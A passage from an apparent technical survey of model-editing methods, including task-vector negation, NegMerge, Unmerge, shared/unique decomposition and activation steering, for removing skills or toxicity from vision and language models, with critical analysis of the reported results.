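Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured disentanglement in CLIP by checking how often adding a second task vector changed predictions on the first task. Predictions rarely changed near the original weights, but they changed more often once the coefficients exceeded 1. Disentanglement seems to come from pre-training, the initial training on a large dataset. When they fine-tuned vision transformers from random weights and added the eight task vectors, accuracy was about 5 percent, about the same as the untrained models.

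They also found a way to strengthen disentanglement, which is to replace the model with its first-order approximation around the original weights:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\ \theta_{\text{pre}}+\tau) = f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}) + \tau^{\top}\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}})$$

In this linearized model, subtracting the task vector changes the outputs in exactly the opposite way from adding it, whereas in an ordinary model this is only approximately true. Therefore, if fine-tuning didn't change the linearized model's outputs for an ImageNet photograph, negation can't change them either.

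Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues reduced ViT-L/14's average accuracy on the target tasks to 18.0 percent by negating task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning, and to 7.9 percent by negating those from fine-tuning the linearized model. ImageNet accuracy was 72.5 percent in both cases. On ViT-B/32, average target accuracy fell to 24.0 percent with ordinary fine-tuning and 10.9 percent with linearized fine-tuning.

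The drawback of this improvement is that the edited model remains linearized, so each prediction requires computing the gradient term as well as the ordinary output. Negation then loses one of its main advantages, which is that the edited model runs like any other. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) builds on linearized fine-tuning by adding a penalty during training to limit how much a task vector changes the model's behavior on other tasks.

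### A proof for a one-layer transformer

In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that negation works under certain conditions without linearizing the model. In their setting, each task has two labels and one characteristic pattern, a unit vector $\mu$. An input is a sequence of tokens, and its label depends on whether $\mu$ or $-\mu$ occurs more often. The similarity of two tasks is $\alpha = \mu_1^{\top}\mu_2$, which is positive for aligned tasks, zero for unrelated ones and negative for contradictory ones.

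The theorem concerns a model with weights $\theta_{\text{pre}} + \tau_1 + c\,\tau_2$ that should still perform task 1 but fail task 2. A negative $c$ subtracts the second task vector.

- For unrelated tasks, any $c \le 0$ works as long as its magnitude is not too large.
- For contradictory tasks, a range of negative values works, and its lower end is on the order of $-1/\alpha^2$.
- For aligned tasks, the theorem covers only small non-negative values of $c$, and only if the tasks are not too similar. It does not guarantee that subtraction works.

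The proof's assumptions differ from practice in several ways. The model is a transformer with one layer and one attention head, so the result doesn't cover skills built up over many layers. The tasks have two labels and a single pattern, which excludes writing code or solving a problem in steps. Fine-tuning starts from random weights, so the proof omits pre-training, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found to be essential in real vision transformers.

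The starting point also makes forgetting easier than it is in practice, where the finished model has the skill to be removed. Here, the model has never learned task 2, so for unrelated tasks, a coefficient of zero already counts as successful unlearning.

To test the theory, Li and colleagues trained a pre-trained vision transformer to tell odd digits from even ones. They colored the digits red or green, and in task 1 the color matched the label 95 percent of the time. They then varied how often the same color rule held in task 2:

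| Relation between tasks | Color rule holds in task 2 | Best $c$ | Task 1 accuracy | Task 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 50% | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Aligned | 90% | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Contradictory | 5% | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |

These accuracies are almost exactly what a model would score if it classified the digits by color alone. In the contradictory case, swapping the two answers would turn 5 percent accuracy into 95 percent. Li and colleagues take the results as support for the theorem, but they show that a model can follow one color rule instead of another, and provide little evidence about removing the ability to recognize odd digits.

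Their language-model test targets the text of a Harry Potter book rather than a skill, but its results fit the prediction about similar tasks. Subtracting the book's task vector from Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion weights, lowered a score for reproducing the text by 37 percent. The score fell by 35 percent for the next book in the series and by 15 percent for *Pride and Prejudice*.

### Combining several fine-tuned models

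One fine-tuning run may give a much better task vector than another. Kim, Han and Choe (2024), in *NegMerge*, found that target accuracy after negation varied by up to 15 points depending on training settings such as the amount of data augmentation. Settings that removed more of the target skill also tended to lower ImageNet accuracy more.

Their method, NegMerge, uses all the runs instead of choosing one. They fine-tune 10 to 30 copies with different settings and compare the resulting task vectors weight by weight. If every vector has the same sign for a weight, they keep the average change. Otherwise they set the change to zero. Changes of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 become 0.02, while changes of 0.01, −0.02 and 0.03 become 0. They then subtract the merged vector in the usual way.

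With 30 vectors, only 5 to 10 percent of the weights typically change. If the signs were independent coin flips, all 30 would agree on about one weight in 540 million, so the agreement is not due to chance. Kim and colleagues infer that changes with consistent signs encode the skill, while the others mostly reflect training settings.

They tested this on Cars with ViT-B/32, whose original accuracy was 59.6 percent. Subtracting only the consistent changes reduced accuracy to 27.4 percent, while subtracting a plain average of all the vectors reduced it to 31.7 percent. Subtracting only the inconsistent changes still reduced it to 40.2 percent, so those changes are evidently less useful but not just noise.

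NegMerge improves modestly on the best single vector. On ViT-L/14, it reduced average target accuracy to 17.3 percent, compared with 19.2 percent for the best single vector, at the same ImageNet accuracy. Linearized fine-tuning helps much more. On ViT-B/32, the best single vector from a linearized model reached 8.9 percent, and NegMerge lowered that to 8.0. NegMerge adds little computation for someone who would train many copies anyway to find good settings, but a lot for someone who would otherwise train one.

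*Unmerge* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) sets a harder standard by comparing edited models with a model retrained without the unwanted classes. The experiments used ResNet-50, an image classifier, and removed groups of five classes, such as trees, from a 100-class dataset. In models that began from pre-trained weights, ordinary negation cut accuracy on the unwanted classes to 2.3 percent, but accuracy on held-out test images was 72.8 percent, compared with 80.5 percent for the retrained model. NegMerge did only slightly better, at 73.5 percent. Tang and colleagues attribute the loss to directions that the unwanted and remaining classes share. Their method, which limits changes along those directions, reached 79.3 percent.

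### Arithmetic and coding in language models

Few studies have tested negation on language-model skills. Kim and colleagues expect NegMerge to work on language models but tested it only on image classifiers.

*Reasoning Vectors* (2025) provides the clearest test. It subtracts a vector for mathematical reasoning from a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on the GSM8K word problems fell from about 45 to 33.4 percent, so the model kept nearly three quarters of its score, whereas ViT-L/14 kept less than a third of its average accuracy on the target tasks.

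Subtracting the vector lowered accuracy by 11.8 points, while adding it raised accuracy by at most 4.9. The paper describes the effect as symmetric because adding the vector improved accuracy, even though the gain was smaller than the loss. One possible reason for the difference is that subtraction damaged the model more generally as well as weakening its reasoning, but the GSM8K score alone isn't enough to confirm this.

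Studies of other ways to remove these skills show why control tasks matter. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) tests a neuron-deletion method that removed math skill while preserving coding. When the researchers tried to remove coding and preserve math, the model produced nonsense even with 0.01 percent of its neurons deleted. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that lowered accuracy on GSM8K word problems while preserving plain arithmetic, so a low score on word problems doesn't show that a model can no longer add.

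### Whether the skill is gone

The MNIST result suggests that the edited model still had part of the skill but failed to express it. After negation, ViT-L/14 classified only 2.7 percent of the digits correctly. A model that couldn't distinguish the digits would get about 10 percent right, even if it always gave the same answer. To score that far below chance, ViT-L/14 must still have been responding to differences between the digits.

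After the edit, CLIP could lose accuracy on digits even if they are still distinguishable in its image vectors. The class-name vectors stay fixed during the edit, so accuracy falls whenever the image vectors stop lining up with the right names. Images of sevens, for example, could still form a distinct group but lie closer to the wrong name. Training a small new classifier on the edited model's image vectors would show whether the digits remain distinguishable.

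Kim and colleagues offer heatmaps as evidence of forgetting. The heatmaps mark the parts of an image that most affect the score for a class, and after NegMerge they no longer highlighted the cloud in a satellite image. But this could also happen if the model still detected the cloud and had only stopped connecting it with the word "cloud".

Tang and colleagues measured the distance between the internal features of the removed and remaining classes, and compared it with the same distance in the retrained model. For tree classes in the model that began from pre-trained weights, the distance differed from the retrained model's by 22 percent before any edit and by an average of 67 percent after negation. Negation made the model fail on trees without making its features more like those of a model that had never been trained on them. This measure doesn't show whether the trees could still be identified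 from those features.

Reading a language model's outputs is a useful first step. *Less is MoE* (2026) examines a Qwen model whose GSM8K accuracy fell from 35.9 to 0.8 percent after a tiny fraction of its internal dimensions was removed. The researchers read all 1,319 answers and found that the share with real reasoning had fallen from 60.0 to 4.2 percent. Many answers were garbled copies of the question with the names changed. The model had mostly stopped producing solutions, so its score is a poor measure of its knowledge of math.

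A test with short answers can help show whether a model has lost a skill or only the ability to write long solutions. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) gives models simple sums and checks only the first token of the answer. Removing a layer near the middle of the network still sharply reduced accuracy, so the damage affected arithmetic itself and not just the writing of a long solution. The same check would be easy to run after negation, alongside the stricter test of whether brief further training restores the skill.

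## What weight subtraction damages and how the vector can be cleaned

A model fine-tuned on toxic comments also learns grammar, the tone of web arguments and where comments usually end, because it needs all of these to predict each comment word by word. The task vector contains all these changes, so negation subtracts them along with the toxicity. *Ethos* (Gao, Niu and colleagues, 2024) and *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) give this as the main reason negation harms unrelated abilities. Hu, Li and colleagues point out that even a model trained to lie needs fluent language and a coherent story. Both groups, and later Damirchi and colleagues, try to split the task vector and subtract only the harmful part.

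### Evidence that the vector carries general skill

Hu, Li and colleagues give an example of subtraction damaging a model's conversation format. They trained one LoRA module for LLaMA-7B on ordinary instructions and answers, and another on the same instructions with false answers written by ChatGPT. They then subtracted the false-answer module from the ordinary one and asked the resulting model whether a tortoise or a hare is faster. With a coefficient of 0.6, the model repeated the same few sentences about the tortoise's shell. With a coefficient of 1, it gave a one-line answer, then kept writing the markers that open user and assistant turns, alternating between "tortoise" and "hare". Both modules had learned how a conversation is laid out, and the subtraction apparently cancelled much of that.

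Gao and colleagues measured the damage on OPT-1.3B, with a toxic vector from Civil Comments and the same coefficient for every edit:

| Model | Toxic generations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.5% | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 52.0% | 12.4 |
| Negated task vector | 1.0% | 16.6 |
| Non-toxic fine-tuning plus negation | 1.0% | 12.7 |
| Non-toxic fine-tuning plus negation of a filtered vector | 0.0% | 12.6 |

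The last two edits combine negation with fine-tuning on an equal amount of non-toxic comments. Those comments share the format and casual tone of the toxic ones, so the fine-tuning restores much of what negation removes. The fine-tuning alone prevented nearly all of the perplexity increase. The filter that distinguishes Ethos reduced perplexity by only another 0.1 points. Plain negation would also have looked better with a smaller coefficient, since Gao and colleagues found that perplexity surged only when the coefficient exceeded 0.5.

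The table also shows that this explanation is incomplete. Fine-tuning on toxic comments improved perplexity by about 0.1 points, while negation worsened it by 4.1, so negation does far more than reverse what the model learned. It moves the model to weights that were never tested in training. Even if the toxic comments taught the model nothing new about grammar, a large move could do harm by changing directions that the model uses for all text. Leaving those shared directions unchanged should help whether the damage comes from lost learning or from the move itself.

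Not every toxic vector does this much harm. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted a LoRA update from GPT-2 Large, perplexity rose by only 0.2 points. But Gao and colleagues also used LoRA throughout, so LoRA alone doesn't guarantee a harmless vector.

### How badly plain negation does on LLaMA2-7B

Damirchi and colleagues say that plain task vectors fail to reduce toxicity effectively on LLaMA2-7B, and they attribute this to the shared component. All their figures for plain negation match those in the earlier *Model Surgery* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024). Negation lowered the RealToxicityPrompts score from 51.4 to 17.3, the ToxiGen score from 79.1 to 73.1, and the average over four control tasks from 35.9 to 31.5.

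So the statement holds for ToxiGen but not for RealToxicityPrompts, where negation cut toxicity by two thirds. Negation also lowered the model's scores by 8.9 points on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, 4.7 on TydiQA, which tests question answering in several languages, and 3.9 on MMLU. The GSM8K score stayed level, but at under 15 percent it had little room to fall. WikiText perplexity rose from 6.10 to 7.69.

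The weak ToxiGen result may be due to a mismatch in the data rather than to shared components. Wang and colleagues built their vector from Jigsaw's collection of toxic comments, much of it open abuse, whereas ToxiGen statements rarely contain a slur. A vector built from open abuse may have little to do with politely worded prejudice. Hate speech is a closer match to ToxiGen, yet the hate-speech vector of Lu, Isonuma and colleagues didn't help on this model either. Their test allowed only a weak edit, however, so the two experiments don't show which explanation is right.

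Wang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the non-toxic Jigsaw comments instead of negation. This raised the ToxiGen score to 86.7 and lowered the control average to 22.9. They traced the increase in toxicity to abusive comments that the dataset labels as non-toxic. Negation was the better use of this data, despite the damage it caused.

When Wang and colleagues trained the toxic copy for more passes, the resulting vector generally removed more toxicity. But by the time it removed nearly as much as their own method, the model's general ability had dropped substantially.

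### Splitting a task vector into shared and unique directions

Damirchi and colleagues identify general skill by comparing the toxic copy with copies of the same model fine-tuned on other data. If training on toxic text, physics problems and questions about Rome all changed the weights along the same directions, those directions probably serve a general purpose.

They work on one weight matrix at a time. Let $W_i$ be the change that fine-tuning run $i$ made to that matrix. Singular value decomposition factors it as

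$$W_i = U_i \Sigma_i V_i^{\top}$$

The columns of $V_i$ are input directions, the entries of $\Sigma_i$ measure how strongly the update responds to each, and the columns of $U_i$ are the output directions it produces. Together, the columns of $U_i$ span the column space, which contains every output that the update can add. The projection matrix

$$P_i = U_i U_i^{\top}$$

keeps the part of a vector that lies in this space and deletes the rest.

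Damirchi and colleagues then multiply the projections of two updates. A direction that lies in both column spaces has eigenvalue 1 because $P_1P_2$ leaves it unchanged, while a direction in one space that is perpendicular to the other has eigenvalue 0. Each eigenvalue in between is the squared cosine of an angle between the two spaces. Fine-tuning runs never align perfectly, so they count every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.85 as shared, which allows an angle of up to about 23 degrees.

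With the shared eigenvectors as the columns of $Z$, the split and the edit are

$$W_{\text{shared}} = ZZ^{\top}W, \qquad W_{\text{unique}} = W - W_{\text{shared}}, \qquad W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{pre}} - \lambda W_{\text{unique}}$$

For toxicity, they repeat the comparison with several other models and remove the shared part each time.

A two-dimensional case shows the procedure. Suppose that toxic fine-tuning and physics fine-tuning changed a small matrix as follows:

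$$W_{\text{tox}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{phys}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of the toxic update point in different directions, so they span the whole plane and $P_{\text{tox}}$ is the identity matrix. Both columns of the physics update lie along the first axis. The product of the projections is therefore

$$P_{\text{tox}}P_{\text{phys}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

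The first axis has eigenvalue 1 and counts as shared. The second has eigenvalue 0. This splits the toxic update into

$$W_{\text{shared}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{unique}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Plain negation would change both rows of the original matrix. Subtracting only the unique part leaves the top row alone.

The threshold is a sharp cutoff. Suppose the toxic update produces outputs along a single line and the physics update along another. If the lines are 10 degrees apart, the eigenvalue is 0.97, so the method treats the whole toxic update as shared and subtracts none of it. At 30 degrees, the eigenvalue is 0.75 and the method subtracts the whole update, although most of it points the same way as the physics update.

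Projections also don't depend on sign or strength. Replacing $W_{\text{phys}}$ with $-W_{\text{phys}}$, or with a hundredth of it, gives the same $P_{\text{phys}}$. This matters because one of the comparison models is Llama-2-Chat, which Meta trained to avoid harmful answers. If toxic fine-tuning moved the weights along some direction and Meta's training moved them the opposite way, the method counts that direction as shared and doesn't subtract it, though it may be exactly the one to subtract.

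Two of the comparison models are also described by their makers as uncensored, though Damirchi and colleagues call the comparison vectors unrelated to toxic text. Different fine-tuning runs can learn some of the same toxicity. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues trained a toxic copy of OPT-6.7B on hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Negating its task vector lowered toxicity probability from 0.82 to 0.56 on prompts about disabilities, a topic the training data did not cover.

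If a comparison update changes every output direction even slightly, its projection is the identity matrix and the entire toxic update counts as shared. LoRA updates avoid this because they have low rank, but full fine-tuning usually doesn't. Applying the method to fully fine-tuned models such as Llama-2-Chat would seem to require first discarding singular vectors with small singular values, and the published procedure specifies no cutoff.

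### What the decomposition achieved

Damirchi and colleagues trained one toxic copy of LLaMA2-7B on ToxiGen and another on RealToxicityPrompts, using a variant of LoRA with rank 256. Their main text mentions seven comparison models, though their appendix lists ten. The scores below include *Model Surgery*, a different weight edit that adds a direction learned from activations to about 1 percent of the weights:

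| Edit | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Control average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Plain task vector | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| *Model Surgery* | 39.9 | 5.17 | 34.9 |
| Unique component only | 32.1 | 5.90 | 34.2 and 34.7 |

The last edit has two control averages because each toxic copy produces a separate edited model. Presumably each toxicity score comes from the model edited with the matching dataset. If so, the table doesn't show whether one edit does well on both tests. The "47% toxicity reduction" in the abstract is a drop of 47 points on ToxiGen, or 59 percent in relative terms.

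The loss on control tasks shrinks from 4.4 points to between 1.2 and 1.7, and toxicity falls much further than with the plain vector, but it is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the decomposition. Wang and colleagues trained the plain vector on Jigsaw comments with different settings. Damirchi and colleagues trained theirs on the same two datasets that supply the toxicity tests, which should help on those tests with or without any cleaning. Subtracting the same two toxic vectors without decomposing them would help separate these effects, but that comparison is missing.

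Damirchi and colleagues' experiment with the number of comparison models is better evidence, because it varies the cleaning and keeps the toxic data fixed. Larger coefficients lowered toxicity, but past a certain point they also lowered control scores. Control scores fell fastest when the only comparison models were Llama-2-Chat and an uncensored version of it, and more slowly as more models were added. Vector length could explain part of this, since each comparison removes more of the toxic vector, and subtracting a shorter vector changes the model less at any given coefficient. But they also report that using all the comparison models gave the best balance between toxicity and control scores, which length alone wouldn't explain.

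Comparing damage at equal levels of removal would settle the point. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026), which applies negation to robot-control models, uses a selection rule of this kind. It takes the smallest coefficient at which the robot never completes the unwanted task, then selects for the highest success rate on the control tasks.

Damirchi and colleagues tested coefficients up to about 5 on the unique part of the vector. When Lu, Isonuma and colleagues subtracted a whole toxic vector from LLaMA2-7B, a coefficient of 0.14 was enough to ruin the model's fluency. The vectors come from different training runs, so the coefficients aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the unique part is short.

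The eigenvalue threshold has a narrow useful range. At 0.8, too much of the toxic update counted as shared, and toxicity stayed higher. When the threshold was too high, control accuracy fell sharply as the coefficient grew. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 reduces the permitted angle only from about 27 to 23 degrees. It counts in the method's favor that the researchers also used 0.85 for their image experiments and did not pick a separate value for toxicity.

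Those image experiments also test the premise that shared components hold general skill. For each of ten datasets, Damirchi and colleagues added a weighted combination of the other datasets' task vectors to CLIP. Average accuracy rose from 46.7 percent to 58.3 percent with whole vectors, 61.5 percent with only their shared components and 55.3 percent with only their unique components. Shared components transferred better, but the unique ones still added almost nine points on tasks they did not come from, so subtracting a unique component will probably do some damage too.

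### Extraction before subtraction

Two years earlier, Hu, Li and colleagues had proposed a method that needs only one comparison. They call the LoRA module trained on ordinary instructions the expert and the one trained on false or toxic answers the anti-expert. They multiply out each module's $BA$ and treat every row of the result separately. For an expert row $v^+$ and the matching anti-expert row $v^-$, the general direction lies halfway between them:

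$$g = \frac{v^+}{|v^+|} + \frac{v^-}{|v^-|}$$

They project $v^-$ onto $g$, call the result general capability, and treat the remainder as the deficiency. The edit subtracts only the remainder from the expert:

$$\text{Ext}(v^-) = v^- - \frac{v^- \cdot g}{|g|^2}\,g, \qquad v' = v^+ - \lambda\,\text{Ext}(v^-)$$

If $v^+ = (1, 0)$ and $v^- = (0.6, 0.8)$, the general part of $v^-$ is $(0.8, 0.4)$ and the remainder is $(-0.2, 0.4)$. With $\lambda = 1$, subtracting only the remainder from $v^+$ gives the edited row $(1.2, -0.4)$, while subtracting all of $v^-$ would give $(0.4, -0.8)$.

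The first entry has grown from 1 to 1.2, so the edit has made the expert stronger. This always happens, because the remainder simplifies to

$$\text{Ext}(v^-) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(v^- - |v^-|\,\frac{v^+}{|v^+|}\Big)$$

whatever the angle between the rows. Extraction before subtraction is therefore the same as subtracting the anti-expert at half strength and scaling up the expert. If the two rows are equally long, the result is $(1+\lambda/2)\,v^+ - (\lambda/2)\,v^-$. The formula doesn't measure how much the two modules have in common, and it assigns a "general" part to the anti-expert even when the rows are perpendicular. What it does is add more of a good module while subtracting a bad one, much as Gao and colleagues did with non-toxic comments.

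The half strength also fits the paper's observation that direct subtraction did somewhat better on toxicity at the same coefficient. Extraction gave better results overall because it could be used with much larger coefficients. In the truthfulness tests, direct subtraction produced noticeably repetitive text at coefficients above 0.6.

Extraction improved truthfulness only slightly, and not in every setting. Hu, Li and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On the multiple-choice questions, the expert trained on the Alpaca-GPT4 instructions chose the right answer 33.3 percent of the time, compared with 33.5 percent after direct subtraction at its best coefficient and 36.0 percent after extraction. When the models wrote their own answers, ChatGPT rated 31.3 percent of the expert's answers as true, compared with 32.3 percent after direct subtraction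 and 34.6 percent after extraction. With an expert trained on a different instruction set, WizardLM, direct subtraction and extraction were about equal, and on OPT-6.7B extraction brought no gain on the multiple-choice questions.

The toxicity results are stronger. The anti-expert here learned from the toxic instruction data of Zhang and colleagues, and the test used their 200 instructions. Hu, Li and colleagues excluded models that repeated themselves heavily, so garbled text could not pass as success. The ability average below covers MMLU, BBH and grade-school math:

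| Edit | Toxic answers, Alpaca-GPT4 | Ability average | Toxic answers, WizardLM | Ability average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (expert) | 12.5% | 25.1 | 14.5% | 25.0 |
| Direct subtraction | 10.0% | 24.5 | 16.0% | 25.1 |
| Extraction first | 6.0% | 22.6 | 10.5% | 23.7 |

With Alpaca-GPT4, the number of toxic answers fell from 25 to 12 after extraction and to 20 after direct subtraction. The fall to 12 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the two methods could be.

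The ability scores are less favorable than the paper's conclusion that the method does not harm basic abilities. That conclusion rests on the truthfulness edits, which barely changed the average scores. The toxicity edits, whose scores are in the appendix, did more damage with extraction than with direct subtraction, because extraction made a stronger edit possible. The Alpaca-GPT4 model's score on math problems solved step by step fell from 11.5 to 6.5 percent.

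The researchers also removed both faults in sequence. The order affects extraction but not direct subtraction, because in extraction the first edit changes the expert that the second one uses. With Alpaca-GPT4, the two orders left 7 and 5 percent of answers toxic, a difference of four answers in 200, which is too small to show which order is better.

### What each method treats as worth keeping

The methods rest on different ideas of what general skill looks like in a weight change:

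| Method | Part of the change left alone | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Directions that toxic fine-tuning barely changed | Non-toxic text of the same kind |
| Damirchi and colleagues | Output directions that other fine-tuned copies also changed | Other copies of the same model |
| Hu, Li and colleagues | The component halfway between a good module and a bad one | One module trained on good answers |

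Gao and colleagues reason that the original model already knows grammar, so further training barely changes the directions that encode it. They decompose the weights of the model fine-tuned on non-toxic comments into directions, express the toxic vector in those directions, and set the small entries to zero. In OPT-1.3B, most entries were close to zero and a few were large.

This conflicts with the approach of Damirchi and colleagues. Suppose every fine-tuning run makes the same large change, perhaps because they all teach the model to write shorter texts. Gao and colleagues would subtract that change because it is large, while Damirchi and colleagues would keep it because it is common. They would do the reverse with a small change that only toxic text produces. A direct test would be to subtract only the part that each method keeps. If that part is general skill, control scores should fall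 while toxicity stays about the same.

*Unmerge* learns which part of a model's existing task vector lies in a "forget" subspace and subtracts only that part, so it doesn't need a separate task vector for the unwanted behavior.

UniDetox, by Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, avoids splitting the vector at all. It uses the original GPT-2 XL and a toxic copy to generate readable text that is more probable under the original than under the copy, excluding tokens that are improbable under the original. It then fine-tunes other models on this text. To a first approximation, this training moves GPT-2's weights against the toxic vector. On LLaMA2-7B, it halved toxicity probability from 0.58 to 0.29, but MMLU fell from 41.7 to 36.3 percent and the output became much more repetitive. A lower learning rate reduced the repetition but left toxicity probability at 0.55.

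Another option is to produce a cleaner vector during fine-tuning. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) adds a penalty that makes the task vectors of different tasks more nearly perpendicular. On the CLIP model ViT-L/14, accuracy on the target tasks after negation was 10.2 points lower when the penalty was added to an existing fine-tuning recipe than with the recipe alone. The method requires control over the fine-tuning run, which anyone who builds a toxic copy to subtract already has.

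## Subtracting a steering direction during generation

Because steering happens during generation, operators can vary its strength within a single answer or steer only a small part of the answer. Much recent work on toxicity does this because subtracting the same vector at every token tends to make the text worse.

### Finding a toxic direction

The steering direction is usually the difference between the mean activations on toxic and non-toxic examples. Activation addition, an earlier and simpler method that Turner and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts. In 2024, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on toxic and non-toxic comments. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Its weights form a vector of the same length as the activation, so the vector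 used to detect toxicity can also be subtracted from the activation.

A direction that predicts toxic text does not necessarily cause the model to write it. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* therefore starts from toxic text the model generated. The researchers mask one token at a time and label it toxic if masking it sufficiently lowers the classifier's toxicity score for the whole continuation. For each toxic token, they compute the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the final activation, which shows how to change the activation to make that token more likely. They then use singular value decomposition to extract the few directions that these gradients share.

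In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) took steering directions from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rebuilds each activation from a few features out of a long list, and each feature has its own direction in activation space. They fed in a string of profane and derogatory terms, noted which features responded to the most tokens, and discarded the irrelevant features by hand. This procedure favors swear words over politely worded prejudice, and they acknowledge that their definition of toxicity is narrow.

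A larger autoencoder can make steering less effective. On Gemma-2-2B, toxicity after steering was 0.062 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 with an autoencoder of about 65,000 features than with one of about 16,000. The larger autoencoder had split toxicity into narrower features, so subtracting a single feature's direction removed less toxicity. Subtracting the sum of the toxic features' directions reduced the gap to 0.01.

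### Constant offset and projection

Let $d$ be a direction of length one. Steering can subtract a fixed amount of it, or only as much as the activation $h$ contains:

$$h'_{\text{offset}} = h - \alpha d, \qquad h'_{\text{projection}} = h - (d^{\top}h)\,d$$

With $d = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 2$, the two operations give:

| Activation | After subtracting $2d$ | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) |
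| (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (−3, 1) | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

The offset changes the first activation even though it contains none of $d$, whereas projection leaves it unchanged. The offset also removes too little of $d$ from the third. But in the last row, projection moves an activation that was already far from the toxic side back toward it.

Projection is harmless only if ordinary text has a component near zero along $d$. Suppose that harmless text averages 5 along $d$ and toxic text averages 7. Projection moves both to 0, which is further from normal than the toxic text was. An affine version avoids this by moving the component to the harmless average $c$:

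$$h' = h - (d^{\top}h - c)\,d$$

With $c = 5$, harmless text at the average stays where it is and toxic text moves by 2.

*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* uses a partial projection, $h' = h - \beta Ph$, where $P$ projects onto several toxic directions and $\beta$ sets the share to remove. On Mistral-7B, perplexity stayed close to the original until $\beta$ reached about 0.7 and then rose sharply, so the researchers chose 0.5. A projection multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix, so it can also be built into the weights.

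### Layer, tokens and strength

Many researchers steer in the middle of the network. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, search for a direction between roughly a quarter and four fifths of the way through the layers. But for toxicity, Cho, Kim and Ko (2025), in *DAPI*, got the best results at the last layer. Steering GPT-2 Large at layer 1, 12, 24 or 36 left toxicity at 0.36, 0.31, 0.16 and 0.09, compared with 0.42 without steering. They had trained their vectors on last-layer activations, which gave that layer an advantage. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* also found the last layer most effective on Mistral-7B.

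Steering at the end of the network is close to penalizing particular words. If $W$ is the matrix that converts the final activation into a score for each possible next token, then

$$W(h - \alpha d) = Wh - \alpha Wd$$

The second term gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed penalty or bonus, regardless of the text, according to how well the token lines up with $d$. Cho and colleagues list the tokens closest to their vectors, and most are swear words. But the tokens closest to the vector trained on identity hate include "gays", "lesbians" and "LGBT". Subtracting that vector makes the model less likely to name these groups, even in a sentence that defends them.

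A change at an earlier layer passes through the remaining layers, so its effect depends more on context. Attention also carries the altered activations into the processing of later tokens. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) argue that steering every token reduces fluency because this disturbance builds up over the text. A change after the last layer affects later tokens only through the word the model chooses.

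Methods also differ in which tokens they steer. Siu and colleagues apply some methods to every token, including those in the user's prompt, and another only to tokens after the instruction. Cho and colleagues change only the activation that produces the next token.

Steering strengths are easier to compare when researchers express them relative to the length of the activation. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers stories between calm and storm, uses this scale to test eight strengths from 0.05 to 0.5, for a total of 224 combinations of layer and strength. This scaling would remove much of the tenfold gap between the Gemma and Qwen coefficients in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, which arose because Qwen's activations were shorter.

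Choosing the strength also requires a limit on damage, similar to the perplexity limit that Ilharco and colleagues set for negation. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests first finding the point where the output collapses, for example because the model favors the same few tokens whatever the prompt, and then picking the strength below that point with the largest effect that still meets a quality requirement. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) instead fixes the required coherence and finds the matching coefficient by repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 10. This lets it compare methods at equal coherence, which is fairer than comparing them at equal coefficients. The test questions shouldn't be used to choose the strength, so *Playing Devil's Advocate* tunes it on one half of the questions and tests on the other.

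### One toxic direction or several

Cho and colleagues trained five probes on Wikipedia discussion comments, one each for insults, identity hate, obscenity, threats and other toxicity. Before generating each token, they average the activations over the text so far and find the probe vector with the highest cosine similarity to that average. They subtract only that vector, or nothing if the similarity is negative. They also adjust the strength of the subtraction at each step according to how much it would change the model's predictions.

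They tested the method, DAPI, on the 1,199 hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, with up to 20 generated tokens per prompt and scores from Perspective API. They reran the early methods on GPT-2 Large for comparison:

| Method | Toxicity score | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.415 | 18.77 |
| Activation addition | 0.332 | 22.31 |
| Single probe vector | 0.224 | 20.11 |
| DExperts | 0.149 | 58.18 |
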